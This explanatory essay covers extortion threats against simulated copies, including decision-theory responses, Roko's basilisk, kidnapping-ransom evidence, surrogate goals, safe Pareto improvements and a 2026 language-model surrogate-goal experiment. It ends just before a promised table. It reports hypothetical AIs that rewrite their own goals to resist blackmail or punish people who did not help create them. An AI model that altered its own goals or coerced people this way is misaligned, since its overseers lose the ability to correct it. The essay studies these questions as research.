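Some threateners don't take the target's policy into account at all. If a program sends demands to everyone and always follows through, refusing can't change what it does. But if the target therefore gives in to such programs, every threatener has a reason to use one. Proponents of policy-based refusal answer that the target should give in only if nobody deployed the program in the hope that targets would give in. This rule removes the incentive to deploy such programs, provided that the people who would deploy them know about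 it. If someone deploys one without knowing the rule, the target refuses and loses 50, and the copies suffer.

A threatener can choose policies too, which is the deeper problem. One model of blackmail gives the two sides different procedures. The threatener works out the target's best response to each policy the threatener could adopt, then picks the policy that turns out best for itself. The target works out which policy was picked, takes it as given, and responds as well as it can. In the running example, the threatener finds that "torture unless paid" gets it 10 units and that no other policy gets it anything, so it makes the threat and the target pays. If the two sides swap procedures, the target finds that "never pay" is its best policy, and the threatener leaves it alone.

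The side that takes the other's policy as given loses. The two sides can't both use the winning procedure, because each would need the other's answer before it could reach its own. If each ignores the other's policy and does what would have worked against a more flexible opponent, the copies suffer. This is a commitment race in which timing plays no part, and it persists when both sides follow functional or updateless decision theory. Advising the target to choose the policy that draws the best response for itself from the threatener doesn't help if the threatener has received the same advice.

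Defenders of refusal think the situation isn't symmetrical. Both parties to a trade want it to happen, so each will help the other check its promises. A target of extortion would prefer that the encounter had never happened, so it has no reason to examine proof that the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat. Targets can also agree among themselves to refuse. These are reasons to expect that refusal will often win, but they don't prove it. The threatener can counter the first by binding itself to torture the copies if the target declines to look at the proof.

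The number of agents on each side may matter more than their decision theories. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, finds that when one powerful agent faces many potential victims, extortion is effective and hard to resist, while brinksmanship (threatening to wreck a deal that both sides want) is ineffective. To protect its reputation, the powerful agent may threaten even a target that it knows will refuse. The argument for refusing doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that a predicted refusal stops the threat.

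Armstrong contrasts this with a single victim that faces many potential threateners, like a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Each threatener has less to gain from making an example of the victim, since any fear it creates will mostly benefit other threateners. When two superpowers can't ignore each other and have no clear default, he thinks extortion and brinksmanship are essentially the same and no particular behavior is best.

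### Conceding just rarely enough

A target can also respond to threats with the rule described earlier for the ultimatum game, refusing unfair demands just often enough that the threatener would do better by behaving fairly. As before, let *d* be the threatener's gain from a concession and *c* its loss from carrying out the threat, and let *f* be what it would get by behaving fairly. The threatener does worse by making the threat if the target's chance of conceding is below (*f* + *c*)/(*d* + *c*).

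The rule works very well in Chicken. Suppose a crash loses each driver 100, while a driver who holds course against one who swerves gains 5 and the other loses 1. If both swerve, each gets 0. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an average gain of 2 each. If one driver has thrown out his steering wheel, the rule allows the other to swerve with a probability just under 102/105, or 97 percent. The reckless driver then averages a little less than 2, so he would have done better to toss the coin. The driver who follows the rule loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 for a driver who never swerves.

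It is much less effective against simulated torture. The threatener's fair payoff is zero in that case, which gives the earlier limit of 9 percent and expected loss of about 46. The table shows how these figures would change if carrying out the torture reduced the threatener's payoff more, with everything else unchanged.

| Threatener's loss from the torture | Target may concede up to | Target's expected loss if threatened | Chance that the copies suffer |
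|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 46 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% | 30 | 50% |
| 40 | 80% | 18 | 20% |
| 100 | 91% | 14 | 9% |

If the threatener loses 100 by carrying out the torture, a single refusal wipes out its gains from ten successful threats, so the target rarely has to refuse. If it loses only 1, the target has to refuse ten times to wipe out the gain from one success. The rule relies on the threatener's own losses to deter it, and simulating torture causes the threatener very little loss.

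The rule is more useful against very large threats. A threat against 1,000 copies would cost the threatener 100 units to carry out, so the target may concede up to 91 percent of the time. About 91 copies would then suffer on average, compared with all 1,000 if the target always refused. The average stays below 100 however many copies the threatener runs, because a threatener that only breaks even can't spend more on torture, on average, than it collects. It never collects more than 10 units, which is enough to torture 100 copies.

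To apply the rule, the target has to know how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the torture. Suppose the threatener would lose 1 by torturing the ten copies but convinces the target that it would lose 10. The target then concedes half the time, and the threatener gains an average of 4.5 per threat. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much their threats would hurt them. Under the rule, a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should never concede, and many targets of simulated torture would be in that position.

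The threatener might also repeat its demand. If it can make the demand 20 times before it has to carry out the torture, and the target makes a fresh random choice each time, the chance of at least one concession rises from 9 percent to about 85 percent. To prevent this, the target has to choose once and keep to the result. But it may then turn down a later offer that is better for an honest reason, for example because the other side has learned something new. LessWrong users who debated the rule did not find a general way to reopen negotiations without letting the threatener exploit repeated demands. They also could not point to a formal version of the decision theory that implies the rule.

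### Threats that nobody sends

In acausal extortion, the threatener sends no message. The target works out for itself that some agent, perhaps one that is far away or doesn't exist yet, would punish it for not complying. In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a powerful future AI might have a reason to torture people who had imagined it but had not helped to bring it about. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea on the site, and it became famous as Roko's basilisk. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says that many accounts omit that other LessWrong users did not generally accept the argument.

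The LessWrong version of *Roko's basilisk* explains the argument with two agents, Alice and Bob, who follow timeless or updateless decision theory and know each other's source code. Alice lives before Bob. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice can read this in his code, so the threat can influence her before Bob exists.

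This works only if Alice knows the AI very well. If she has only imagined a vengeful AI and hasn't read its code, her idea of it would be the same whether or not the real AI turned out to be vengeful, so the AI can't influence her by actually being vengeful. By the time it exists, she has already helped or not helped, and torturing copies of her would use up resources without changing that. The AI would do best to have her believe in the punishment and never have to carry it out. An ordinary threatener is also tempted to back down, but it can show its target a program that will carry out the torture regardless, which an AI that doesn't exist yet can't do.

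In one attempt to rescue the argument, the AI binds itself to punish everyone who refused, because this policy supposedly does better on average across all the ways history might have gone. But the policy does better only if people in the past could tell that the AI would adopt it, so this version has the same problem as the original argument.

A target that is only guessing also has little reason to comply. Suppose it thinks a particular future agent has a one in a thousand chance of punishing it if it refuses, and it would lose 10 by complying. It should comply only if the punishment is worse than losing 10,000, which at the rates in the running example means torturing more than 2,000 copies. The threatener would lose over 200 by doing this, more than 20 times what it is asking for, which makes the threat even harder to believe. The target can also imagine other future agents that would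 punish it for complying, and it has no evidence about which will exist.

Refusal is also easier here than against an ordinary threat. An agent disposed to ignore such threats gives the threatener no reason to follow through, and it doesn't have to worry that a demand will arrive by mistake. It can also decline to think the matter through, since a threat can't influence a target that never works it out. A LessWrong moderator gives mostly this advice to people who become anxious about the basilisk. He thinks studying the argument further tends to make the anxiety worse, and recommends exercise, sleep, friends and, if the worry persists, a therapist.

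These reasons depend heavily on how little a human can know about a future AI. Two advanced agents might predict each other much better, by simulating each other or by proving short theorems about what the other would do. For that reason, some people who are confident that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans still worry about it between advanced agents. An advanced target could adopt a policy of refusing, but the threatener could adopt an equally stubborn policy, and there would be no message that either could decline to read.

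## Does refusing to pay deter kidnappers?

No one has observed a threat against simulated minds, so the closest field evidence on refusal comes from kidnapping for ransom. Kidnappers also threaten people the target cares about, and some governments have announced that they will not pay. The best-known of these policies is American. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a RAND Corporation study, traces it to March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. The gunmen demanded, among other things, the release of Robert F. Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this demand, he replied that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and that answer became general policy. The gunmen heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian within hours.

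Officials mostly defend the policy as a deterrent. David Cohen, then US undersecretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, claimed in 2012 that kidnappers "prefer not to take U.S. or UK hostages" because they know they won't receive a ransom. Researchers who have tested this claim disagree about it.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The strongest statistical support for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They examined politically motivated kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 in three groups of countries. One group was the United States and Britain, and another was the rest of the European Union. The third was ten countries with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Eight of those ten are also in the EU, so the last two groups are far from independent. Jenkins reports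 how often kidnappers won concessions in each group:

| Hostages | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other EU | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten paying countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and his co-authors used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. A Poisson model suits counts of rare events, such as kidnappings in a month, and the changepoints are dates when the underlying rate shifts. They estimate that kidnappers' success in winning concessions encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period since 1978. Each range covers the estimates for different groups of countries, and the paper's abstract doesn't give margins of error.

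According to this analysis, concessions raised the median rate of kidnapping by 80 percent for the EU group after 2006 and by 72 percent for the ten paying countries after 2008. It also estimates that the United States and Britain would have seen an 87 percent increase if they had made concessions. The university's press release, Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, presents this figure as a comparison between countries, with those that negotiated facing up to 87 percent more kidnappings than those that didn't pay. That is a different claim, and the raw counts of hostages don't support it. In the release, Sandler says that a government that gives in to free one person can expect kidnappers to take about one more.

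Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) compared how past concessions, violent endings and deaths affected later incidents, and found that concessions contributed most to future kidnappings. A study of ransoms in West Africa also found some support for a link between ransoms and later terrorism, although Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, a commentary on the study, calls the result "far from the last word".

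More frequent concessions may not always lead to more terrorism. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (Arin, Feess and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,435 hostage incidents with clear demands in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005, using a regression that lets the effect of concessions change direction. Raising the rate of successful negotiation increased later terrorism up to a rate of about 20 percent, and tended to reduce it beyond that. Terrorism could fall from its peak and still be more frequent than under strict refusal, so the finding doesn't show that a government could safely pay everyone. But if the estimate is right, a government that usually refuses and sometimes gives in may be choosing badly. The study measures terrorism generally, not just kidnapping, and its data end before the recent wave of ransom payments to jihadist groups.

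### Why the counts show no clear deterrent

Jenkins worked mainly from historical cases and simple counts. The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, with 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (1993 data are missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. He finds no clear pattern in these numbers and warns that an average of about eight a year is too few to support confident conclusions. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusing to pay, also had the most victims. Britain had 149 cases, followed by France with 143 and Germany with 108.

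*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the think tank New America, similarly finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. It covers 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. These counts aren't adjusted for how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places, so they can't show how many Americans kidnappers would have taken under a different US policy.

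Both sets of findings could be correct. Horner's release lists 84 American victims since 2001, more than from any other country. If concessions would have raised that number by 87 percent, it would have been about 157. Americans would have been the most frequent victims either way, but the policy would still have spared more than 70 people. Sandler likewise says that Americans will be the main target whatever their government does.

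It is hard to know who actually paid. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, European governments all deny paying ransoms, but there is plenty of evidence that they do. It also calls the evidence that kidnappers are less interested in Americans largely anecdotal. A researcher who records a secret payment as a refusal will underestimate how often kidnappers succeed, even though the kidnappers know they were paid. Newer data don't remove this problem. Kim, George and Sandler (2021), in *Introducing Transnational Terrorist Hostage Event (TTHE) Data Set, 1978 to 2018*, recorded up to 50 details of each of 1,974 incidents, but they relied on media reports. Liu and Eisner (2024) point out in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* that many kidnappings are never recorded, especially in armed conflicts.

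Kidnappers also often take whomever they can find. Jenkins summarizes a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which found little sign that jihadist groups selected victims by nationality. Criminal gangs sometimes seize a foreigner first and then sell the captive to terrorists. A government's refusal to pay can't protect its citizens from a gang that learns their nationality only after the abduction. Jenkins adds that al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa may have taken Europeans simply because they were easier to reach. In the statistics, this could look like a response to European ransoms.

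Comparing nationalities could also hide an effect of paying. If a French ransom buys weapons and vehicles for a group that kidnaps people regardless of nationality, some of the additional victims will be American. Ransoms would then cause more kidnappings without making French citizens more likely to be taken than anyone else. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility.

Families and companies often pay when a government won't. Argentina's government refused to make concessions to urban guerrillas in the 1970s, so the guerrillas turned from officials to corporate executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government instead released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and eventually 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Uruguay's government refused to make concessions,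 but kidnappings continued there too. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, mainly, Jenkins thinks, because the governments had suppressed the groups responsible, often brutally.

Brandt and his co-authors found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, because religious fundamentalists dominated the period they studied. This doesn't quite contradict Jenkins, who describes the arrest of kidnappers and the destruction of whole groups, since a group can lose members and still go on kidnapping.

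Governments have sometimes tried to stop private ransom payments. In the encyclopedia entry *Ransom Kidnapping*, Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude that limiting families' ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but may affect how long captivity lasts and how many victims die. Jenkins is more sceptical, noting that Italy and Colombia both banned ransom payments for a time with little apparent effect. He tentatively concludes that there is better evidence that paying encourages kidnapping than that refusing deters it.

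### What happened to the hostages

Hostages from the United States and Britain, whose governments refused to pay, fared much worse than other Western hostages. In New America's data, captors murdered 41 of 225 Americans (about 18 percent), 14 of 137 Britons (about 10 percent), and about 4 percent of all other Western hostages. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81 percent of those from EU countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33 percent of Britons and 25 percent of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four Americans it held there died.

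Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist captors executed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of other Westerners. Refusal to pay probably explains only part of this difference, since these groups were also unusually hostile to the United States, as Jenkins points out. They murdered 32 percent of their British hostages, compared with 6 percent for other kidnappers, although the British government's policy was the same in both cases. However, some of the other kidnappers wanted only cash and got it from private parties.

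France's change of policy allows a comparison within one country. After a failed rescue in 2010, President Sarkozy decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's data date from that raid or later. Five of those 12 hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for attempted or threatened raids, so paying fewer ransoms can't account for every death. France also continued to pay some ransoms.

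### From captives to copies

The evidence about reputation and repeated threats should carry over to simulated copies fairly well, because payment invites further demands whether the hostages are people or copies. In the 1980s, the United States secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping to free hostages in Lebanon. Kidnappers released some hostages but seized others, so they still had people to trade.

Kidnappers may also doubt that a government will keep refusing to pay. The American policy has always had exceptions, since the government lets families pay and lets other governments make concessions on its behalf. The political scientist Danielle Gilbert told New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that the policy was "one of the great myths of U.S. foreign policy". According to CSIS's *Biden’s Hostage Diplomacy, Explained*, the United States doesn't have a no-concessions policy, though most Americans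 believe it does. Some kidnappers assume that a successful rescue was a disguised payment. A target of simulated torture that declares it will never pay may likewise be disbelieved, particularly if its allies also care about the copies and might pay.

Refusal might work better for copies than for captives, for two reasons. First, a threatener that chooses which mind to copy usually knows whom it intends to threaten, so it can consider that target's reputation. Second, terrorists often gain publicity, recruits or protection from bombing by holding or killing hostages, even if nobody pays. A threatener that only wants resources has no comparable reason to torture copies after a refusal, except to build a reputation.

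But captives are scarce and take a lot of resources to hold, which may not be true of copies. In the running example, threats are profitable if more than one target in eleven concedes. A kidnapper also spends resources on taking and holding each captive, whether or not anyone pays. If this uses *k* units per captive, and his other gains and losses match the threatener's, kidnapping is profitable only if more than (*k* + 1)/11 of his targets concede.

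The table applies this formula to the concession rates for Americans and for the ten paying countries in 2001–2013. The costs are invented, and those in the last row include a serious risk of arrest.

| Threatener | Cost before any answer (*k*) | Threats pay if the share conceding is above | Gain per threat at 10.7% | Gain per threat at 23.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ten copies | 0 | 9% | +0.2 | +1.6 |
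| Kidnapper with little fear of arrest | 1 | 18% | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Kidnapper who is likely to be caught | 5 | 55% | −4.8 | −3.4 |

Refusing as often as the United States did would deter the kidnapper in the second row, who could profit from the paying countries. The kidnapper in the third row loses under either policy. This fits Jenkins's observation that families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. The journalist Jason Rezaian made a related point about governments that detain foreigners, telling New Hampshire Public Radio that he thinks the right question is how to make them lose more by doing it.

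The threatener with copies would still make a small profit at the American rate. If three copies were enough to frighten its targets, it could profit even when only one target in thirty conceded. So a policy could prevent many kidnappings and still be too lenient to deter threats against copies.

Refusing to pay can also protect a government's citizens because kidnappers can hold only so many captives. A kidnapper with room for one would rather take someone whose government pays 24 percent of the time than someone whose government pays 11 percent, if he can tell them apart. The stricter government's citizens are then safer, even if kidnapping them would be profitable too. A threatener with enough computing power can threaten both targets instead of choosing one.

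Copies might be expensive to run, however. If the threatener had to spend 1 unit running them to convince the target that they existed, it would face the same costs as the kidnapper in the second row. Refusing as often as the United States did would then make its threats unprofitable.

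## Can the target change what it cares about so that the threat does less harm?

A threat of simulated torture works on a compassionate target because the target loses 5 units for each tortured copy. Fred's analyst offers to reduce this loss to zero. He gets Fred to admit that he never chose to care about simulated people, and that the concern developed after a self-centred adolescence. General Thud doesn't share this concern, and his career hasn't suffered. Fred agrees that he would prefer that the aliens couldn't use his concern to threaten him.

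An agent that stopped caring could refuse at no loss to itself, without precommitment or an unusual decision theory. But Fred wants the torture to stop, and the procedure would only stop him from minding it, so by his present standards it achieves nothing. If he wanted only contentment, he could go further and learn to prefer the universe exactly as it is. The argument for the procedure also applies well beyond simulations. If the aliens threatened to destroy China instead, anyone who cared about China would have the same reason to stop caring. An agent that gave up every concern a stranger could threaten would be impossible to extort because, like a rock, it would want nothing.

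The threats might not stop either. In the running example, the threatener would keep sending demands to agents that claim to be indifferent if it thought more than one in eleven of them were lying and would give in.

A target that really has stopped caring about the copies refuses such a demand, and ten copies suffer. Before the change, it would have handed over 10 units and no copy would have suffered. The copies' pain is just as bad for them, but it no longer counts as a loss to the target. The target has also lost its reason to help copies in other situations, such as when a careless researcher mistreats them. And the change doesn't help a selfish target that fears it may itself be a copy, unless it can also stop minding its own pain.

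### Making surrender painful

An agent can keep its concern for copies and add a dislike of giving in to threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that starts out caring only about paperclips. The AI worries that somebody could control it by threatening to kill people or destroy paperclips. It therefore rewrites its utility function, the rule by which it values outcomes, so that giving in to blackmail is enormously bad for it, and it makes sure that potential blackmailers know.

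The penalty has to be very large. If the target in the running example adds a penalty of 45 for conceding, it loses 55 by conceding and 50 by refusing, so it refuses. But if the threatener runs twelve copies instead of ten, the target loses 60 by refusing, so it concedes again. With a penalty too large for any number of copies to outweigh, the target is in effect precommitted to refuse. The threatener can also rewrite its own goals so that it strongly dislikes leaving a threat unfulfilled.

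Miller and colleagues give three conditions under which an agent would usually want to change its goals. It must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of the change. An agent could show others its code, or a group of agents could agree on a program that inspects everyone's code and reports only their goals. Other agents would still be suspicious, because an agent does best by convincing them of a change that it hasn't made. An agent might also change its goals but hide a virus that later restores the old ones.

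The new goal must also distinguish blackmail from ordinary bargaining, which Miller and colleagues think would not be easy. An agent that hated every kind of concession might be unable to bribe some enemies into becoming allies.

In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet hostile agents that will want to hurt it, so it visibly changes its goals to make green paperclips extremely harmful to it. Its enemies respond by making green paperclips. The changed agent hates this, but there are now more paperclips, which is all it originally wanted.

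### Giving the threatener a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adds to draw threats away from what it originally cares about, chosen so that losing it does no harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. He was then at the Center, a London organisation that studies how to reduce suffering. Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017.

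In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice adds to her goals a strong wish that nobody ever create a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter, and she tells Bob. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, if that threat moves her at least as much and is no harder to carry out. Alice may still pay, because she now dreads the sphere. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a platinum sphere instead of killing her.

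In the running example, the target could come to mind the threatener wasting 1 unit of its own resources as much as it minds the torture of ten copies. The threatener can now demand 10 units and threaten to burn 1. Carrying out this threat loses it 1, exactly as torture would, and the target is just as likely to pay. If 30 percent of targets concede, a hundred threats have these results:

| | Threats of torture | Threats of waste |
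|---|---|---|
| Threatener's net gain | 230 | 230 |
| Targets' payments | 300 | 300 |
| Copies tortured | 700 | 0 |
| Targets' further loss, by their original concerns | 3,500 | 0 |

The targets that refuse still lose 3,500 in total by their new concerns, which is why they take the threats seriously, but they lose nothing they originally cared about when a threat fails. The same is true if a commitment race binds the two sides to incompatible positions, because the clash destroys 1 unit and hurts nobody.

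The added goal should not interfere with the agent's ordinary behavior. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur, so caring about them would rarely affect what Alice does. Waste is common, however, and a target that hated all of it might spend its time stopping other agents from burning their own money. Baumann suggests a dormant goal that becomes active only when somebody makes a threat. The target would then mind only waste that carries out a threat. To do that, it has to recognize threats and tell them from trade, so it still faces the problem of defining extortion.

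The surrogate goal should also be separate from the original one. If Alice chose "prevent murder", a death threat would target both goals. A goal that can be violated to different degrees is safer than a yes-or-no goal, such as preventing one sphere from being made. If the target minds the waste of 2 units as much as the torture of twenty copies, a threatener that wants to raise the stakes can threaten to waste more units instead of adding torture.

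Several targets that care about the same copies would have to coordinate their surrogate goals. A single threat against the copies puts pressure on all of them. If each target adopted a different surrogate goal, the threatener would need a separate threat for each, so it might prefer to threaten the copies instead. Baumann would like agents with similar original goals to have similar surrogate goals, but he doesn't know how they would arrange this. Some agents might prefer an unusual surrogate goal because fewer threats would be aimed at it.

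Baumann also considers a more ambitious version, in which the agent adopts the goal of preventing something it originally wanted. For example, the target might come to dread the threatener using its computers to give ten copies happy lives. If the target then refused to give in and the threatener carried out the threat, it would do some good. He thinks this version is particularly likely to fail.

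Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and argued that the change in goals would not last. Once Alice dreads the sphere as much as death, she has the same reason to protect herself from threats about spheres, either by adopting a third goal or by deleting the second. Baumann replies that she could also come to care about keeping her new goals, although he is unsure how to build such a commitment. An agent that follows updateless decision theory might not need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of answering threats of waste as it would threats of torture.

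### Why the threatener must be no worse off

A surrogate goal keeps the copies safe only if the target concedes to threats of waste as often as it would have conceded to threats of torture. Suppose the target concedes to 30 percent of torture threats but, since waste harms no one, to only 20 percent of waste threats. The threatener expects 2.3 units from a threat of torture and 1.2 from a threat of waste, so it threatens torture. Because the target must concede as often as before to prevent this, extortion remains just as profitable.

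Baumann calls the ideal surrogate goal "threatener-neutral", meaning that it leaves threateners neither better nor worse off. If a change in goals made threateners worse off, they might punish the target to discourage others from doing the same. While a target is still deciding whether to change, only harm to something it already cares about, such as the copies, can deter it. If the change made threateners better off, they would make more threats. Baumann does not rule out combining a surrogate goal with a policy of refusal, but he suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for refusing is directed at that goal.

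With exact neutrality, the threatener has no reason to prefer either threat, but a small bonus can make it prefer the harmless one. If the target minds the waste of 0.9 units as much as the torture of ten copies, a threatener facing the same 30 percent chance of concession expects 2.37 from the harmless threat and 2.3 from torture.

Changing prices could upset this balance. If computing became cheaper and torturing ten copies cost only 0.5, the threatener would expect 2.65 from threatening torture, more than from either version of the waste threat. The target could avoid this by caring about the waste of however much the torture would have cost, instead of a fixed amount, but it would then need to keep track of what torture costs the threatener.

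### Safe Pareto improvements

A change to how agents bargain is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) developed the idea for players who send representatives to play on their behalf. By default, the players would tell their representatives to do their best in the original game. They can instead agree to have the representatives consider only some of the available strategies and value the outcomes differently.

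Instead of predicting which strategies the representatives will choose, the players can rely on weaker assumptions, for example that representatives never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, the change is safe if every outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome of the old one.

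The surrogate goal with the small bonus passes this test in the running example, provided that the threatener switches to threats of waste and neither side changes its demands or its readiness to concede. If the threatener makes no threat or the target concedes, the outcome is the same as without the surrogate goal. If a threat fails, the threatener gets −0.9 instead of −1, and the target, judged by its original concerns, gets 0 instead of −50.

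Two armies could similarly reduce harm by simulating their war and accepting the result, or by holding a lottery for the disputed territory that gives each side the same chance it would have of winning the war. They would not need to agree on a fair division. Two AIs committed to different standards of fairness could likewise keep their incompatible claims and still agree to make the resulting conflict less destructive.

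### Would each agent choose to take part?

Everyone can be better off if all agents adopt such a change, but each may hesitate to adopt it alone for fear that the others will bargain harder. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, using programs that read each other's code. Each agent has beliefs about the programs it might meet and chooses its own program, the one it expects to do best on average against them. Since these beliefs can be wrong, the programs can clash.

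In the main example, two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting. One side gets a payoff of 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, and the other side gets the reverse. A third slot gives each of them 1, and both get nothing if they don't meet. If each assistant expects the other to yield, both insist on their favourite slot and the meeting never happens.

The proposed remedy is a renegotiation program, which works out what both sides' default programs would do. If the result would be wasteful and both sides name the same improvement, the program carries it out. Otherwise, it does what its default program would have done. With these programs, the two assistants could still make their incompatible demands and then fall back on the third slot.

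DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate, as long as it is certain that nobody will treat it worse for being willing. If the two sides fail to agree on an improvement, the agent gets what it would have got without renegotiating.

The agents could still insist on different improvements and repeat the conflict that renegotiation was meant to end. To avoid this, each program can specify a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on the other program, and the two then select an outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, each agent can secure at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those that can't be improved for one agent without making the other worse off.

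For the assistants, that payoff is 1. In the running example, the worst efficient outcome for the target is to pay, and the worst for the threatener is to gain nothing. If a threat failed, the target would therefore lose at most 10 instead of 50, and the threatener would lose nothing. An agent can safely accept a fallback that is no better for its rival than complete surrender would have been, because the rival then gains nothing by provoking a conflict to reach it. The theory doesn't guarantee any more than this.

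These results depend on agents that can read each other's programs exactly and that commit at the same moment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda lists both as assumptions to relax or understand better. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous choice, but its researchers haven't checked this carefully. They also want to know what happens if agents judge each other only by rough signs, such as whether a rival uses safe Pareto improvements at all. A rival that doesn't use them might then bargain harder against every agent that does.

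The agenda also reports a flaw in the program that produces the guarantee. The program offers its fallback to any agent with a renegotiation program, including one that has become more aggressive because the fallback exists. The obvious fix is to withhold the fallback from such agents, but the Center has not yet formally confirmed that this works.

Agents that would gain from a safe Pareto improvement may already have made it impossible. The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use such methods without any special effort, but it worries about hasty commitments that rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

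### Promises that outsiders can check

A surrogate goal requires others to see what an agent really cares about, which is especially hard when a human makes the decision. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises others can check afterwards from what the players did. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce such promises.

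In one example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can press its claim with its navy or with a diplomatic announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. The countries could instead write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper and reveal them together, having promised to settle the dispute in a way that depends on what they wrote. If both write "announcement", each gets 3.2. If only one writes "navy", it gets 5 and the other gets 2. If both write "navy", the outcome is less terrible than certain war.

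The paper game has the same structure as the real one, so the countries would presumably write down whatever they would otherwise have done. If they do, neither does worse, however aggressive it is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a computer can quickly determine whether an improvement of this kind exists. It is much harder to decide whether the players could make a safe improvement by giving up some of their options. If the players can prove to each other what they would have done by default, some safe improvement exists whenever sensible play could lead to a wasteful outcome.

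A threatener and its target could use such a promise too. They might agree that after a refusal, the threatener will publicly burn 1 unit and torture no one. Observers can check that the unit was burned, but they can't easily check that no copies are suffering on a private computer. The threatener at least has no financial reason to cheat, since torturing copies as well would only add to its losses.

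### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can hold a surrogate goal, in this case preventing a threatener from burning its own money. Their 101 scenarios each have an ordinary version and a surrogate version. In the ordinary version of one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours.

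They compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, teaches the model to answer a burning threat as it would answer the ordinary threat.
- A three-step procedure has the model detect a burning threat, rewrite it as the ordinary threat and then respond, each in a separate conversation.
- A variant of that procedure uses a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

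Because the conversations are separate, the model responds without the information that the original threat was harmless. That information might make it less likely to give in.

The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. For each method, they compared the model's rate for burning threats under that method with its rate for ordinary threats before any change. The score is the squared difference between these rates, averaged over the scenarios and corrected for sampling noise. A score of 0.001 would correspond to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

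Fine-tuning came closest to the desired behavior, with the three-step procedure just behind, and both did much better than the simple prompt. This order was the same across the models, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The researchers also wrote 1,216 situations in which money might burn for some reason other than a threat, where a surrogate goal should make no difference. These are their rough estimates of how much each method changed the models' choices:

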